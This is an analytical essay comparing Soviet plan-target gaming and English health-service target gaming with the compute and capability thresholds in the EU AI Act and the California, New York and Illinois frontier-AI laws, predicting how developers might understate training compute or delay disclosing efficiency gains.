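# What planned-economy target gaming predicts for quantitative thresholds in AI regulation

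## Targets in planned economies and numerical thresholds in AI rules

In a planned economy, a central authority, rather than prices and competition, decides what farms and factories produce. The Soviet Union ran one from the end of the 1920s until 1991, and the states it dominated after 1945 copied it. Moscow set numerical targets, such as rubles of machinery or tons of meat. Over those decades managers became very good at gaming, which means satisfying a measured requirement in a way that defeats its purpose, whether lawfully or by fraud.

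Governments have also begun to regulate artificial intelligence using numerical measures. Laws in the European Union and three American states impose extra duties on a company once it has used more than a set amount of computing to train a model, and other rules refer to test results. Because the AI record covers only about three years and the Soviet record about sixty, it is useful to ask what the Soviet record predicts for AI rules.

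### How a plan target worked

*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010), a study of accounting fraud by Soviet managers, describes how quotas passed down the chain of command. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, set the priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, and ministries and local authorities divided the quotas among individual factories, farms and offices. A quota in industry, construction or transport was usually a sum of rubles at fixed plan prices, while a quota for food or timber was a weight or volume.

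Information went up the same chain. Planners could not visit every plant, so they learned most of what they knew about a factory's capacity from the factory itself and the ministry above it, both of which they were also judging.

The judgement rested on the ratio of reported output to planned output, which according to Harrison shaped the rewards and reputations of most officials and managers. Joseph Berliner, an economist who interviewed Soviet emigrants in the 1950s, reported that if a factory's monthly output fell one percentage point short of plan, the director lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. With a basic salary of 1,000 rubles a month and a plan for goods worth 100,000 rubles, a director would receive a bonus of 200 to 500 rubles for reporting 100,000 but no bonus for reporting 99,000. Economists use the term "notch" for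 a point where a tiny change in the measured quantity causes a jump in reward or cost.

The result affected more than the director's own pay. The rest of the management team shared the gains, so fulfilling the plan earned the director their loyalty, while repeated failure could lead to reprimands, reassignment and lasting damage to a career. The plan also had legal force, which made a false report a crime, "deception of the state". Managers had various aims, such as income, promotion and being left alone, but Harrison notes that most of these came down to fulfilling the plan.

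### Why AI regulators count operations

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model is, but they cannot measure that directly. They instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations carried out to train the model, written as a power of ten. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week. The American threshold, 10^26, would take ten times as many.

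Heim and Koessler's case for counting operations starts from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between a model's training compute and its loss, or the size of its errors in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model for worse things and more people come to rely on it. These relationships weaken along the chain. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, points out that loss changes smoothly as compute grows, while practical abilities improve in jumps. During the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance climbed well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 operations.

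The other arguments for compute thresholds are practical. A developer can estimate training compute with little effort before training begins, when a rule can still affect what happens. Outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, can check the estimate without learning the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates or capability tests would be better proxies for danger, but these are much harder to produce and mostly arrive too late to decide which models deserve scrutiny.

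Their boldest claim is that evasion defeats itself, because a developer who cuts training compute to escape a rule will generally end up with a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. If that is right, compute is an unusual target, since a firm cannot lower it without also lowering the danger it stands for. But the claim holds only if the model's architecture and training algorithm stay the same, and they don't. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research estimating that improvements in language-model algorithms are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, they would be equivalent to a 16-fold increase over the three years from October 2023, when the US government first adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations. A model that needed 10^26 operations at the start of that period would need about 6 × 10^24 at the end, which is below even the European threshold.

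Heim and Koessler treat this as gradual drift, to be handled by updating the threshold, rather than as circumvention. That distinction may not matter much to an agency stuck with an old threshold. Because compute is a weak proxy, they sensibly conclude that it should serve only as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, and tests of the model should determine which precautions it needs.

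Regulators must also decide which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large first run in which a model learns from broad data. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, usually took about 1 percent as much compute when they wrote, and developers repeat it many times on the same model. Yet they report that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The three state laws, by contrast, add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards the model for outputs that score well) to the total, and an explanatory recital in the EU's act also favours a cumulative count.

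### The numbers in force by late 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first working compute threshold, 10^26 operations, in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on taking office, but the number remains in state law. No federal statute contains a compute threshold, although there is a proposal for a federal one at 10^25 operations.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. That puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include evaluating models, restricting their access to the market, and fining providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block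 market access*).

The American laws share a template. California's came first, in September 2025. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year is a "large frontier developer" and has most of the duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definitions almost word for word. New York's act was originally very different, and *The new frontier*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, traces how an amendment in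 March 2026 brought it into line with California's.

| Law | Number | Duties above it | Who reports the figure | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | The provider, by notifying the Commission | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Transparency report at each release; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers also publish and follow a safety framework and send in summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No duty to file it; the developer works out whether the law applies | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
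| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Much as California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a statement of ownership | No express duty to file it | The Legislature; a new office in the Department of Financial Services may recommend changes |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | Same as California | Much as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | No express duty to file it | The General Assembly; the state's emergency management agency may recommend changes |

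In the three American states, a developer calculates its own training compute, compares it with 10^26 operations, and decides whether it is covered. The laws list what a transparency report must contain, down to the languages the model supports, but they don't require it to state training compute. New York and Illinois let their agencies ask for further information on the ownership form, so developers there may eventually have to report it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out California's law, says that companies are meant to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies then verify.

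The thresholds cover different numbers of models. In its July note *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring put the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful" and cited analysts' projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass Europe's 10^25 threshold within months. That threshold dates from 2023. The Commission can revise it without new legislation, but as of April 2026 had not committed to doing so, despite requests from experts and member governments. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

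California's process for revising its definitions is slower but more explicit. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether the definitions still fit frontier AI. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler say compute has roughly these advantages, so the department would need a strong reason to recommend a different measure.

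A capability trigger is a rule that imposes duties based on a test result rather than training compute. Europe has one on paper in Article 51, which also covers a model whose high-impact capabilities show up in evaluations, including benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The Commission may designate a model even below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The states leave capability tests to the companies. A large developer picks its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and must describe them in its framework. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says the bill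 prescribes no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks.

New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later violations. The Soviet equivalent would be an enterprise that drafted its own plan and was fined only for departing from it. The federal government has set no fixed trigger for coverage. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for frontier models and, as Crowell & Moring note, left the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers.

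The AI rules closest in form to a production plan are mandated metrics and quotas. These are still mostly proposals, such as limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and quotas for how developers use their compute. The statutes already contain some small numerical obligations of this kind: a yearly framework review and, in Illinois, a yearly audit. A company can meet such a count with a thorough review or a perfunctory one.

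### Targets, thresholds and the forms of gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies to both ruble output and training compute, but the incentives are opposite. A Soviet quota was a target, or floor, that earned an organisation a reward for reaching it, so a factory director wanted the output figure to look large. A compute rule sets a threshold that brings duties or limits once a developer crosses it, so a developer near 10^26 operations has reason to want the compute figure to be small.

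Managers and developers can game either kind of number in four ways. They can hold back, because good results today lead to a stricter target tomorrow, which economists call the ratchet effect. They can aim for the favourable side of a notch, which produces bunching, an excess of cases just past a target or just short of a threshold. They can improve what the planner counts at the expense of what the planner doesn't, which is quality-for-quantity substitution. Or they can lie, as managers did when they added fictitious output to their reports. Russian has a word for this output, *pripiski*, and Harrison takes the existence of such jargon as a sign of how common the practice was.

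## Does the planned-economy record carry over to AI regulation?

A Soviet tractor factory and an AI company have little in common, so the record of one can predict the behaviour of the other only if both work under the conditions that led to gaming. Five conditions matter most:

1. The authority sees a proxy, not the thing it cares about.
2. The supervised party knows more than the authority does.
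3. Much is at stake at the number.
4. The authority revises the number in the light of behaviour.
5. The people who check the number also gain when it looks good.

Conditions 1 to 3 are enough to produce gaming. Condition 4 adds the ratchet effect, and condition 5 helps explain how gaming could go on for decades in plain view.

### How well AI rules meet the five conditions

Soviet planners cared about useful goods but counted tons or rubles. Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning* reported that the chemical industry could not replace its corroding cast-iron pipes with plastic ones. Gosplan, the state planning commission, set pipe quotas in tons, so any factory that switched to lighter plastic pipes would immediately have fallen behind its quota. Weight was a passable measure of pipe output when all pipe was iron. Training compute is a similar proxy, passable as long as developers all train their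 models in roughly the same way.

The knowledge gap between regulators and AI developers is at least as wide as the one between Soviet planners and enterprises. Harrison (2005), in *The Fundamental Problem of Command*, explains that a Soviet superior had the right to know everything but could not handle the detail, so he left subordinates to select and add up the information. Grossman (1960), in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System*, thought this reliance on interested parties was perhaps the system's greatest defect. But Soviet enterprises at least had to report their output within days of the end of the month, whereas California does not require developers to report their compute figure.

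The analogy is currently weakest on the stakes. A Soviet director who narrowly missed the plan lost a large bonus. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. The European maximum is more serious. But a developer that crosses the threshold and complies avoids these fines and pays only for the reports, the framework and, in Illinois, the audit. That cost is modest for a company that can afford 10^26 operations, so it is a weak reason to cheat. Developers would have a strong reason if legislators attached a waiting period or a ban on release to the same threshold.

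Soviet planners tended to base next year's target on this year's output. The economist Alec Nove wrote that a wise director would therefore fulfil the plan by 105 percent but never by 125, an incentive that Martin Weitzman later modeled formally. AI thresholds work differently, because legislators revise them rarely and for every developer at once. Progress can also lead to a looser rule, since European governments have more reason to raise the threshold as more models pass 10^25 operations. A ratchet, in which better performance leads to stricter targets, is more likely where regulators base a standard on what the leading developers have already shown they can do.

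Soviet supervisors answered for the same figures as the factories below them and often helped to inflate those figures. AI regulators have a milder conflict of interest. Their officials earn no bonus when a model stays under a threshold, but their governments want local AI companies to prosper, as France and Germany showed when they asked for a higher threshold.

### Floors, ceilings and the direction of the lie

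A more specific objection is that quotas were floors, while AI thresholds are mostly ceilings, so evidence about people inflating their figures may not apply to people who want to shrink them.

Soviet managers understated what their factories could make when planners set the plan, and overstated what they had made when planners judged the result. Both raised the ratio of reported to planned output. Suppose a factory could produce 120 machines a month but its director claimed it could produce only 100. Its plan would be about 100, which it could meet comfortably in most months. If supplies failed and it made only 95, the director could still report 100.

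Sometimes a single lie both hid resources and exaggerated performance. Harrison mentions a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that used undeclared land to overstate its yields. For example, a farm that grows 2,200 tons on 1,100 hectares yields 2 tons per hectare, but if it declares only 1,000 hectares, its reported yield rises to 2.2.

The lesson that carries over to AI regulation is that people misstate a number towards whichever side of the threshold benefits them. This leads to the following predictions.

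| Measure | Side that pays | Expected misstatement | Soviet counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Below the threshold | Too low | Hidden capacity |
| Test result that triggers duties | Below the threshold | Too low, through weak testing | Hidden capacity |
| Limit on how well a model may predict text | Worse than the limit | Model made to look worse than it is | Hidden capacity |
| Required number of evaluations or reviews | At or above the minimum | Too high, or padded with cheap ones | Fictitious or shoddy output |
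| Required share of compute for safety work | At or above the minimum | Too high, through relabelling | Fictitious or shoddy output |

Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that understates what it can do, whether intentionally or through neglect. It is the closest AI equivalent of the factory that reports only 100 machines.

Invented output is also easier to catch than hidden capacity. A buyer would notice that the goods never arrived, so a supplier who invented output usually needed the buyer to keep quiet. No buyer was left short when a manager hid capacity. Harrison found few cases of it in the party's files, and each came to light because an insider reported the manager for other abuses as well. If companies mostly respond to AI thresholds by understating their figures, regulators should expect to hear about it from employees rather than from customers or rivals.

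AI developers face one constraint that factory directors did not, because their customers and investors want to hear that the model is strong. If a company advertises a high score on one test and shows the regulator a low score on a similar one, outsiders can notice the contradiction. This check does not apply to training compute, since a company can sell a model without saying how many operations it took to train.

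### Was dictatorship to blame?

Gaming on the Soviet scale may have required a Soviet state, with its fear, secrecy and lack of any rival source of figures. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Data*, a survey of Soviet industrial statistics, partly agree, arguing that representative government, competing scholars and free debate limit misrepresentation in the West, though imperfectly. But they also quote Grossman's view that the problems come mostly from "the logic of a command economy and a sellers' market" and that little about them is specifically Russian or communist.

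Ely Devons, who wrote a book about aircraft planning in wartime Britain, described how statisticians in the Ministry of Aircraft Production ended up selecting and manipulating figures to steer policy towards the decisions they favoured. Britain was a democracy, but it had curbed public debate for the war, and the manipulation came from the planners' own staff rather than the factories.

England provided a much better test in the 2000s. From 2001, Tony Blair's government gave each organisation in the English National Health Service (NHS) an annual score of zero to three stars, based on about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the regime "targets and terror" and explicitly compare it with the Soviet one. The penalties were mild by Soviet standards, but managers had reason to fear them. In the first year, the health secretary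 called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without star ratings, so researchers could compare them with England.

According to the official figures, the targets worked. At the end of March 2003, almost no patients in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The target in accident and emergency (A&E) departments was to deal with patients within four hours. The share who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004.

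The ambulance figures are stronger evidence still, because only some calls had a target. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, studied the target of reaching 75 percent of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. Three of the 32 English services met it in 2000–01, before star ratings applied to them, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Less serious calls had no 8-minute target, and one service reached 75 percent of them within 8 minutes at the start of the period and one at the end. Wales had the same category A target without the star ratings. After its service missed the target, the government cut it to 65 percent and then to 60, and the service missed those too.

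Some of the improvement in England existed only in the records. If response times are recorded honestly, the number of calls should fall gradually as the times get longer. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the inspectorate, found services whose records had a sharp break at 8 minutes, and one of them had a large spike there. To test the breaks, the inspectors fitted a line to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the cases they judged significant, the actual number was outside the range that chance would explain. Staff in about a third of the services had "corrected" late arrivals so that they counted as on time.

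This is bunching under a ceiling. The ambulance staff understated a quantity to keep it below a line, and a developer just above 10^26 operations would have reason to do the same. The English evidence therefore counters both the objection about floors and ceilings and the one about dictatorship.

Bevan and Hamblin also give a rare estimate of how much the cheating mattered. The most dramatic corrections to recorded times improved a service's figures by at most 6 percent, while reported performance had risen by up to 20 percent, so most of the gain remains after allowing for them. A more worrying problem is that each service decided for itself which emergency calls belonged in category A, and the share ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues sorted calls by how fast an ambulance could get there, although the inspectors found hard evidence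 of this only once. AI developers have similar discretion when they decide which operations count as part of a model's training.

In the official figures for 2004–05, 96 percent of patients spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77 percent of patients in a national survey reported doing so. Faulty memory may explain some of that gap, and deliberate tactics probably explain some too. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were sure they could treat them within four hours of entry. Others met a separate target, for moving emergency patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, by putting the trolleys in a hallway and classifying them as beds.

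In the worst case, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without falsifying any figures. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This resembles the Soviet practice of sacrificing quality to meet quantity targets.

Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed at between 7 and 33 percent in the studies they reviewed. The low figure seems to come from waiting lists, which auditors found 3 of 41 hospital trusts had deliberately misreported, and the high figure from the ambulance corrections. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so the true share could be above 33 percent. Both estimates are still far below the near-universal fiddling that Soviet emigrants described.

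One reason may be that many people in the health service were not looking for ways to cheat. Bevan and Hood distinguish "saints", who report their own failures, from "honest triers", who neither advertise failures nor hide them, and "reactive gamers", who share the authority's aims but will game a target given motive and opportunity. They expect people working under targets to shift towards gaming over time, because the honest ones see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. AI developers probably vary in the same way, so a regulator who relies on the honest ones should worry that they may start gaming too after a less scrupulous competitor gets away with it.

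Other researchers judge the English targets more favorably. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland and found that the targets cut the average wait by 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. They found no damage to emergency care or the quality of treatment, although hospitals did remove some patients from the lists, temporarily or permanently. Another comparison by the same team, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), found an English advantage in both published and unpublished data, though its size depended on which data they used.

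*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman) used data from all 155 hospital trusts with A&E departments and found none of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted from the four-hour target. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that the target distorted medical decisions, since doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. Yet waits fell by 21 minutes for the patients affected, and mortality fell by 14 percent. These results are evidence against the idea that gaming made the targets worthless, but they don't rule out a good deal of manipulated record-keeping.

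The targets changed what hospitals and ambulance services actually did, but the Soviet patterns also came back in a democracy with a free press. The first, more hopeful finding may not fully apply to AI. LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, concludes that targets with sanctions can work when they measure something important directly and are hard to manipulate, but that gaming may undermine them when they are only proxies. A long wait for surgery is itself a harm to the patient, whereas the amount of computation in a training run matters only because of what it may indicate about the model.

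### Differences that weaken the analogy

English hospitals belonged to the state, so their record cannot show how private companies respond to targets. New York provides partial evidence, because its health department has published death rates after heart surgery since 1989 for hospitals that do not belong to one national service. Bevan and Hamblin cite research showing that such reports give surgeons and hospitals a reason to turn away the most difficult cases. Gaming evidently does not require a single hierarchy under a minister, though private ownership changes the form it takes.

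Competition is probably the most important difference. Grossman blamed the sellers' market as well as the command economy, because Soviet buyers took what they could get. AI customers can go elsewhere, so a developer that holds back its model loses sales. Developers are therefore more likely to stay under a threshold by counting operations in their own favour, or by getting more capability out of each operation, which is lawful and which they want to do anyway. Soviet factories often held back real output, so their record is a better guide to the direction in which AI developers will game a threshold than to the method they will use.

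Because there are few AI developers, an agency could in principle examine every model above 10^26 operations, whereas the Soviet authorities had to watch tens of thousands of farms and factories. But the small number also makes gaming harder to detect statistically. The inspectors who caught the ambulance services had enough recorded calls to see a break in the pattern. With a few dozen training runs in the world, a cluster just below a threshold could easily be chance, so regulators would have to look at the records of individual runs.

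A free press makes concealment riskier. Harrison (2005), in *Economic Information in the Life and Death of the Soviet Command System*, notes that the Soviet government and its main economic committee issued more than 32,000 decrees between 1930 and 1941 and published fewer than 4,000. Outsiders could hardly check results against the unpublished orders. AI laws are public, and journalists and rival companies have strong reasons to look for violations.

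England also had a free press, but exposure did not end the gaming there. The inspectors named the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders. Up to three years later, and after at least two changes of leadership, its control-room staff were still altering response times, including those of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

AI companies can also challenge an unreasonable requirement in court, which Soviet managers could not do. A manager with an unreasonable target could bargain with the ministry or falsify the report. Access to courts should reduce outright lying, since a company that can mount a good legal challenge rarely needs to lie, but it will also give companies a reason to litigate the definition of training compute.

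Technical change casts more doubt on the historical parallel than any of these differences. Soviet managers had sixty years to learn how to meet much the same kinds of target. An AI threshold may become obsolete within three or four years, before developers even try to game it. But people learn to game targets quickly. Star ratings reached the ambulance services in 2002, and by 2003 inspectors were already reporting on the corrected response times.

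## The ratchet effect and hidden capacity

The ratchet effect gives a factory director a reason to hide some capacity, because a good year would bring a higher target. From outside, this is easy to confuse with ordinary saving of effort, in which a director may hold back because the bonus isn't worth the extra work, and would do so even if the target never changed. Bunching doesn't need a changing target either, since the bonus for reaching 100 percent of the plan would attract a director even in the factory's last year of operation. If a planner could convincingly promise to ignore this year's output when setting next year's plan, the ratchet effect would disappear, but the effort-saving and bunching would continue.

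### Weitzman's model

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modelled an enterprise that looks several periods ahead under uncertainty and knows how the planner will revise its target. Simple algebra gives the size of the ratchet effect.

Suppose a director earns a bonus of b for each unit produced above the target. After each year, the planner raises the target by a fraction λ of the excess:

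next target = this target + λ × (output − this target)

The director discounts future income at a yearly rate of r, so a ruble next year is worth 1/(1 + r) rubles today. Suppose the factory makes one extra unit this year and doesn't change its output in later years.

1. The director earns an extra b this year.
2. Next year's target is λ higher, so the director loses bλ.
3. Because next year's excess is smaller by λ, the planner adds λ² less to the following target. That target is therefore higher by λ − λ², or λ(1 − λ), and the director loses bλ(1 − λ).
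4. The loss keeps shrinking by a factor of (1 − λ) each year.

In today's money, the losses form a geometric series that starts at bλ/(1 + r) and shrinks by a factor of (1 − λ)/(1 + r) each year. Its sum is the first term divided by one minus that factor, which simplifies to bλ/(r + λ). Subtracting this from the original bonus gives the effective reward for an extra unit:

b − bλ/(r + λ) = b·r/(r + λ)

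If the planner adds half of any excess to the next target (λ = 0.5) and the director discounts at 10 percent a year (r = 0.1), the effective reward is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth, of the bonus. With a bonus of 60 rubles per unit, the effective reward is 10 rubles and the other 50 are lost.

| Years after the extra unit | Target higher by | Bonus lost (rubles) | Value today (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 27.3 |
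| 2 | 0.25 | 15 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 3.75 | 2.6 |
| All later years | 0.0625 in total | 3.75 | 2.1 |
| Total | 1 | 60 | 50 |

The planner eventually takes back the whole 60 rubles. The director gains only from having the money early, as with an interest-free loan, which is worth 10 rubles today. Patient directors therefore have the least reason to produce more. A director who is about to retire keeps the full 60 rubles, and one who will leave after another year keeps about 33.

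The formula also shows how much capacity stays hidden. Suppose the director would need at least 40 rubles to justify the effort of making one more unit. With a fixed target, the reward is 60 rubles, so the director makes the unit and comes out 20 rubles ahead. With the ratchet, the reward is effectively 10 rubles, so the director doesn't make it. The same is true of every unit for which the director would need between 10 and 60 rubles.

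### Did the ratchet reduce output?

In this model the effective reward for extra output may be small, but it is always positive, so a director who found extra output no burden would still run the factory at full capacity. The ratchet lowers output only in combination with something else, such as the burden of effort or a lump-sum bonus for meeting the plan.

A lump-sum bonus helps explain Nove's remark about stopping at 105 percent of the plan. Suppose a director gets 300 rubles for meeting the plan and 5 rubles for each ton above it. The plan is 100 tons, the factory can make 110, and the planner adds half of any excess to the next plan. Making 110 tons instead of 105 earns another 25 rubles this year but raises next year's plan from 102.5 tons to 105. If next year is normal, the higher plan costs the director 12.5 rubles. If supplies fail and the factory makes only 102.5 tons, it costs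 the director the 300-ruble bonus. With a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, the expected loss is about 41 rubles, or 37.5 after discounting. This exceeds the 25-ruble gain, so the director does better to stop at 105 tons.

If there were no risk of a bad year, the director would do better to run at full capacity, because the extra 25 rubles would outweigh the 12.5 lost next year. Keren, Miller and Thornton (1983), in *The Ratchet*, studied the standard Soviet bonus scheme and found that the ratchet typically, but not always, leads managers to produce below full capacity. Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987), in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, found that managers facing a fixed bonus plus a reward for overfulfilment understate their capacity only under certain conditions, and that a planner can use the ratchet to get them to reveal how fast their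 average capacity is growing.

These results come from models and depend on how the planner behaves. Weitzman's planner follows a revision rule fixed in advance. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) objected that planners usually don't commit to a rule in advance. In their two-period model, the planner doesn't know whether a firm is efficient. The planner offers a bonus scheme, sees what the firm produces, updates its beliefs, and offers a new scheme.

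An efficient firm can gain by hiding its low costs. Suppose the same job costs an efficient factory 60 rubles and an inefficient one 100. A planner who needs the job done and can't tell the factories apart has to pay 100, so the efficient factory keeps 40. Once the planner knows which factory is efficient, the planner can pay that factory only 60 in the next period, so hiding its efficiency is worth 40 rubles to it.

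In the full model, the efficient firm may hide its efficiency or reveal it. To persuade the firm to reveal it, the planner may have to offer a scheme that would be wasteful if there were no second period, and Freixas and colleagues expect the first-period bonus to be higher than it otherwise would be. The ratchet can therefore leave the planner worse off even when no firm hides capacity. Freixas and colleagues also expected some form of ratchet in any long relationship where one side learns about the other, such as taxation. Regulation fits that description, and a legislature can't bind its successors to leave a threshold alone.

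Evidence from modern companies is less favorable to the theory. Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect*, argue that the tests in earlier research could find a ratchet effect where none existed. A rise in targets after good performance isn't enough to show one. If a manager's sales potential grows from 100 to 120 while the target grows from 100 to 110, the target has become easier to meet, so the manager has no reason to regret a good year.

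They therefore used nine annual surveys, from 2011 to 2019, to look at how difficult managers thought their targets were. Good performance led to higher targets, but managers who performed well found their next targets easier. They rejected the ratchet effect for senior managers on this evidence. The pattern was stronger where successful managers knew more than their superiors about future performance, and where long-term commitments were more credible. A company that wants to keep its managers has reason to leave them some of the gains. A regulator probably has no similar reason, since the developers it regulates aren't its employees.

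### Plans lowered late in the year

Soviet ministries also revised targets downwards. Late in the year, a ministry could lower the plan of a factory that was about to miss it. If a factory with a plan for goods worth 100,000 rubles was heading for 95,000, the ministry could cut the plan to 95,000. The factory would then report 100 percent fulfilment without falsifying its output, and the director would keep the bonus.

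This damaged incentives as much as the ratchet did. A director who was confident of a rescue had no financial reason to produce the last 5,000 rubles' worth of goods. The ministry also had its own total to meet, so it had to get the missing output elsewhere, most obviously from a factory running ahead of its plan. Directors of successful factories then had to worry about a higher target this year as well as next year.

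The Welsh government did something similar, though openly, when it twice cut its ambulance target. In both cases, the authority adjusted the number to match the behaviour it was meant to change.

AI thresholds face the same pressure. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concludes that regulators using compute thresholds will have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it may be sensible if the newly covered models are harmless. But an agency with too few staff to examine 300 models would want a higher threshold even if the models were dangerous.

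### What the ratchet predicts for AI developers

If regulators update compute thresholds regularly, as Heim and Koessler recommend, developers also have a reason to think about what regulators will learn from them.

Weitzman's arithmetic needs one change to apply to AI developers. A Soviet director gained b from an extra unit and lost b for each unit added to a later target, but a developer's gain from a strong result and its cost from a stricter rule are separate amounts. Let v be the gain, through sales or reputation, from showing one more unit of capability or efficiency, and let c be the yearly cost of a rule that is one unit stricter. The same series gives a total loss of cλ/(r + λ). With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, a developer does better to hide the result if c is more than 1.2 times v. The incentive can therefore turn negative, which it never did in the Soviet version, and a developer may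 want to hide even a result that cost nothing to produce.

Two features of the AI industry make hiding less attractive. The first is that developers in a close race may be impatient. If a developer values a dollar next year at only 50 cents (r = 1), c has to be more than three times v before hiding is worthwhile. The second is that thresholds apply to every developer. If a regulator responds to the average of five similar companies, each company causes only a fifth of the tightening, and at the original discount rate c has to be more than six times v. If the regulator responds only to the best result, the leading company causes all of the tightening and has the strongest reason to hold back.

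The first of the ratchet model's three predictions is that developers will delay disclosing efficiency gains. A developer that learns to build a more capable model with fewer operations has evidence that the existing threshold is too high, and publishing that evidence makes legislators more likely to lower the threshold.

According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, the leading companies long treated their pretraining loss curves as some of their most sensitive information. These curves show how prediction errors fell from one model to the next, which reveals a lot about a company's data and methods. This secrecy fits the ratchet effect, but fear of competitors explains it at least as well.

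The secrecy partly ended in late 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's curve and proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The charts went back to the first Claude model, from 2023, and included three unreleased models, the latest of which scored well above anything Anthropic had released. A company worried about a ratchet would be unlikely to volunteer evidence of its hidden capacity while its industry was discussing limits on capability.

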